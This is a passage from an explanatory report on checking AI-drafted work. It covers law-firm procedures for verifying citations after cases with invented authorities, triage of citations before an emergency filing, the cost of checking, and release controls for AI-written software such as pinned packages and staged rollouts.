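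According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025), a lawyer can comply with the policy by confirming that a colleague on the case has done the check. This avoids paying two people for the same work, but it brings back the hand-off problem if lawyers can confirm just by asking. The court also ordered the firm to collect an acknowledgment from each of its more than 1,600 lawyers that they had received the policy, though this doesn't show whether they follow it.

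A log can make the confirmation more reliable by recording who opened each source, when, and which version of the draft they compared it with. In *Leiske*, the judge had to ask for much of this information after the errors came out. Filling in the log takes a few seconds per citation. A checker can open a source without reading it, so the log proves only that someone opened it, and it is even weaker evidence if people fill it in from memory.

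Naming a checker also gives the firm someone to blame. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania criticized a senior lawyer who fired a new lawyer over false citations in a memorandum when she had not read the cases herself. Even with a named checker, the signing lawyer should open a few of the sources, including the most important ones. The benefit of naming a checker is inferred from cases and from the experiments on competing tasks, while the log is only recommended.

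### Changes after the check

Lawyers should freeze a draft when the cite-check begins and send any later change to a citation, a quotation or the sentence it supports back to the checker. Software can list what changed between versions, so the checker doesn't have to start again. At 20 minutes per citation, rechecking five citations affected by late edits takes about 100 minutes.

Without a freeze, the rule becomes impractical. Fully rechecking 40 citations after each of eleven rounds of revision would take almost 150 hours, and the Dove Cay document went through more rounds than that. People can also avoid the rule by calling an edit stylistic, so it has to cover every edit by a model, however small. This practice is inferred from the filings where nobody checked the final text.

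Corrections need a full recheck, because one false citation is a sign that the usual checks failed. In the Alabama bankruptcy, two opponents reported Preston's errors on August 21, 2025. Five days later, she filed a supplemental brief and a response that contained more errors, including an invented quotation that she now attributed to a different case. The same thing happened in *Lacey*, *Leiske*, *Lnu* and at Pinsent Masons, so the case evidence for this practice is stronger than for most of the others.

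Judges can limit the damage from false citations by letting lawyers delete them but not replace them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that let a defendant refile a motion without its invented cases but prohibited any "new authority or argument" in their place. This restriction prevents the lawyer from substituting another fake case. However, the client may lose an argument that a real case would have supported, and the remaining citations still need checking.

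A firm may also have to check its filings in other cases. After *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm Butler Snow hired outside lawyers to review more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. The lawyers found no more invented or mischaracterized authorities. At the rough speeds used earlier, looking up that many citations takes about 27 hours, and checking them fully takes about 800. The firm's 2023 policy had already required independent verification, which would have taken far less work at the time.

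### Four hours before an emergency filing

The Sullivan & Cromwell, Dove Cay and Greaves filings were all urgent. A firm can protect time for checking by setting an internal deadline for drafting to stop, and by giving the court login to someone who won't file until the checker approves the document. A partner with a separate login could still file without that approval. This advice is an inference from those three cases, which don't show how many other urgent filings had no errors.

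Suppose a 12-page emergency motion has 40 citations, and the signing lawyer and one checker have four hours left. At 20 minutes per citation, a full check would take more than 13 hours of work. It may take less, because one reading can cover several citations to the same case. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, corrected citations to *BYJU's Alpha* in four paragraphs of its motion. But two people still can't check all 40 in time, so they should remove citations from the motion rather than skip checks.

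The signing lawyer starts by deleting 12 citations that only repeat support for a point, then marks the eight that matter most. These would include the authority for acting without notice to the other side and the cases closest to the facts. The work then goes in this order:

| Step | Citations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The signing lawyer deletes duplicates and marks the essential citations | 40 | 15 |
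| The checker looks up everything left and saves a copy | 28 | 19 |
| The checker searches the sources for the quoted words | 12 | 12 |
| The checker reads the essential authorities and runs a citator on them | 8 | 152 |
| Both compare the final text with the checked version, then file it | All remaining | 30 |

That takes 228 minutes and leaves 12 for problems, such as a case that appears only in a second database. Checking that each case exists comes first because invented cases do the most damage and a lookup takes less than a minute. False quotations are almost as quick to find, and they got through in all three of the urgent filings above. Wrong page numbers don't need their own step because a checker will notice them while reading the passage.

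While the checker works, the signing lawyer can read about nine of the other 20 authorities. The lawyers would then delete the roughly 11 citations that nobody has read and file the motion with the other 17. They can run citation-checking software at the start and investigate the citations it flags first, but they shouldn't assume the rest are safe.

If the reading takes longer than expected, the lawyers should next cut citations for background points. If an essential authority is still unread, the lawyer can ask for more time, or request a narrower temporary order and promise a fuller brief later. In the last half hour, both lawyers should only delete text. Cutting a motion from 40 citations to 17 may weaken it, but a judge deciding an emergency request is unlikely to need a third case for the same point.

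The times are guesses, and nobody has tested this order. A firm could test it by planting errors in an old motion and comparing what different teams find in four hours.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

One objection to all these procedures is that lawyers use AI to save time, and full checking uses up the time saved. Robinson and colleagues cite a survey that mentions possible savings of hundreds of hours a year per lawyer. If checking a brief with 40 citations takes more than 13 hours, checking about 15 such briefs would use up 200 saved hours. Neither the savings nor the checking time was measured, and published timings of complete cite-checks are hard to find.

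The objection is partly right. A lawyer who researches a brief the traditional way has done much of the checking by reading the important cases before writing, while a lawyer who starts with a model's draft still has to read them. The model saves writing time, but it saves reading time only if the lawyer files the brief without reading the cases. A comparison that counts this skipped reading as time saved exaggerates the benefit of AI.

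Lawyers already had a duty to courts to check their citations before AI, so this work isn't entirely new. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 treats the time lawyers spend reviewing a model's draft as billable, so clients will pay for some of it. The easiest way to reduce the checking is to cite less, since each citation a lawyer deletes saves up to 20 minutes.

At $300 an hour, fully checking 40 citations costs about $4,000, but skipping the check can cost far more. Gordon Rees paid its opponents $55,721.20 in legal fees over Preston's filings, and had to investigate her other work and retrain its lawyers. If getting caught would cost a firm that much in fees, checking saves money on average when the chance of getting caught is more than about 7%. Most penalties are much smaller, though, and the client and the court bear much of the remaining cost.

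### Release controls in software

Software teams can enforce more of their rules automatically, because their tools can block package installs and merges. The evidence for the practices below comes mostly from incidents and from the studies of AI-written code described earlier.

| Practice | What it stops | Cost | Way around it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved packages with pinned versions | Invented packages and sudden malicious updates | Reviewing additions and updating old versions | Approving a package by its name alone | Inferred from attacks |
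| Small changes | Changes too large to read carefully | More pull requests to manage | Splitting a large change into parts that nobody reads together | Inferred from review data |
| Tests by someone who hasn't seen the code | Tests that repeat the author's mistake | A second person's time | Changing a test until it passes | Inferred from the Bun rewrite |
| Release to a few users first | Faults that appear only in real use | A slower release and close monitoring | Ignoring the warnings | Inferred from Bun's preview |
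| Human approval for high-risk changes | Dangerous changes that nobody experienced has seen | Senior engineers' time | Approving without testing | Adopted after incidents |

Pinning means recording the exact version of each package so that the installer doesn't automatically take a newer one. In the npm attack of August 28, 2026, a project pinned to an earlier version would not have installed the malicious versions unless somebody updated it. But a team that never updates keeps any security flaws later found in the versions it uses. Waiting a few days before adopting a routine update gives others time to find malicious code, but urgent security fixes need to go in sooner.

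Releasing new code to a few users first catches a fault only if the group is large enough to reveal it. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders a day, 1% of orders normally fail, and a new version causes another 0.5% of orders to fail. If every customer gets the new version, the shop loses an extra 500 orders a day. If 1% of customers get it, the team sees about 15 failures where it would normally expect 10. Chance alone would produce 15 or more on about one day in twelve, so the team could easily dismiss the difference.

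If the team released the new version to 10% of customers, it would see about 150 failed orders in a day instead of 100, an increase that almost never happens by chance. The shop would lose 50 extra orders that day, a tenth of the loss from a full release, as long as the team could quickly return to the old version.

Some code changes do things that can't be undone, such as deleting customer records or sending payments. Others, such as leaving a password in the code, cause no visible failures. Both kinds need a check before release, so it makes sense to require an experienced engineer's approval, as Amazon did after its outages.

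A senior engineer's approval is partly a blocking control, because the system can refuse to merge a change without it, and partly a declaration, because clicking "approve" doesn't show that the engineer ran anything. A team could require the approver to attach the results of a trial run on a copy of the real data. For a change that deletes old customer records, the results would list the deleted records, and the engineer could check them for current customers before approving the change.
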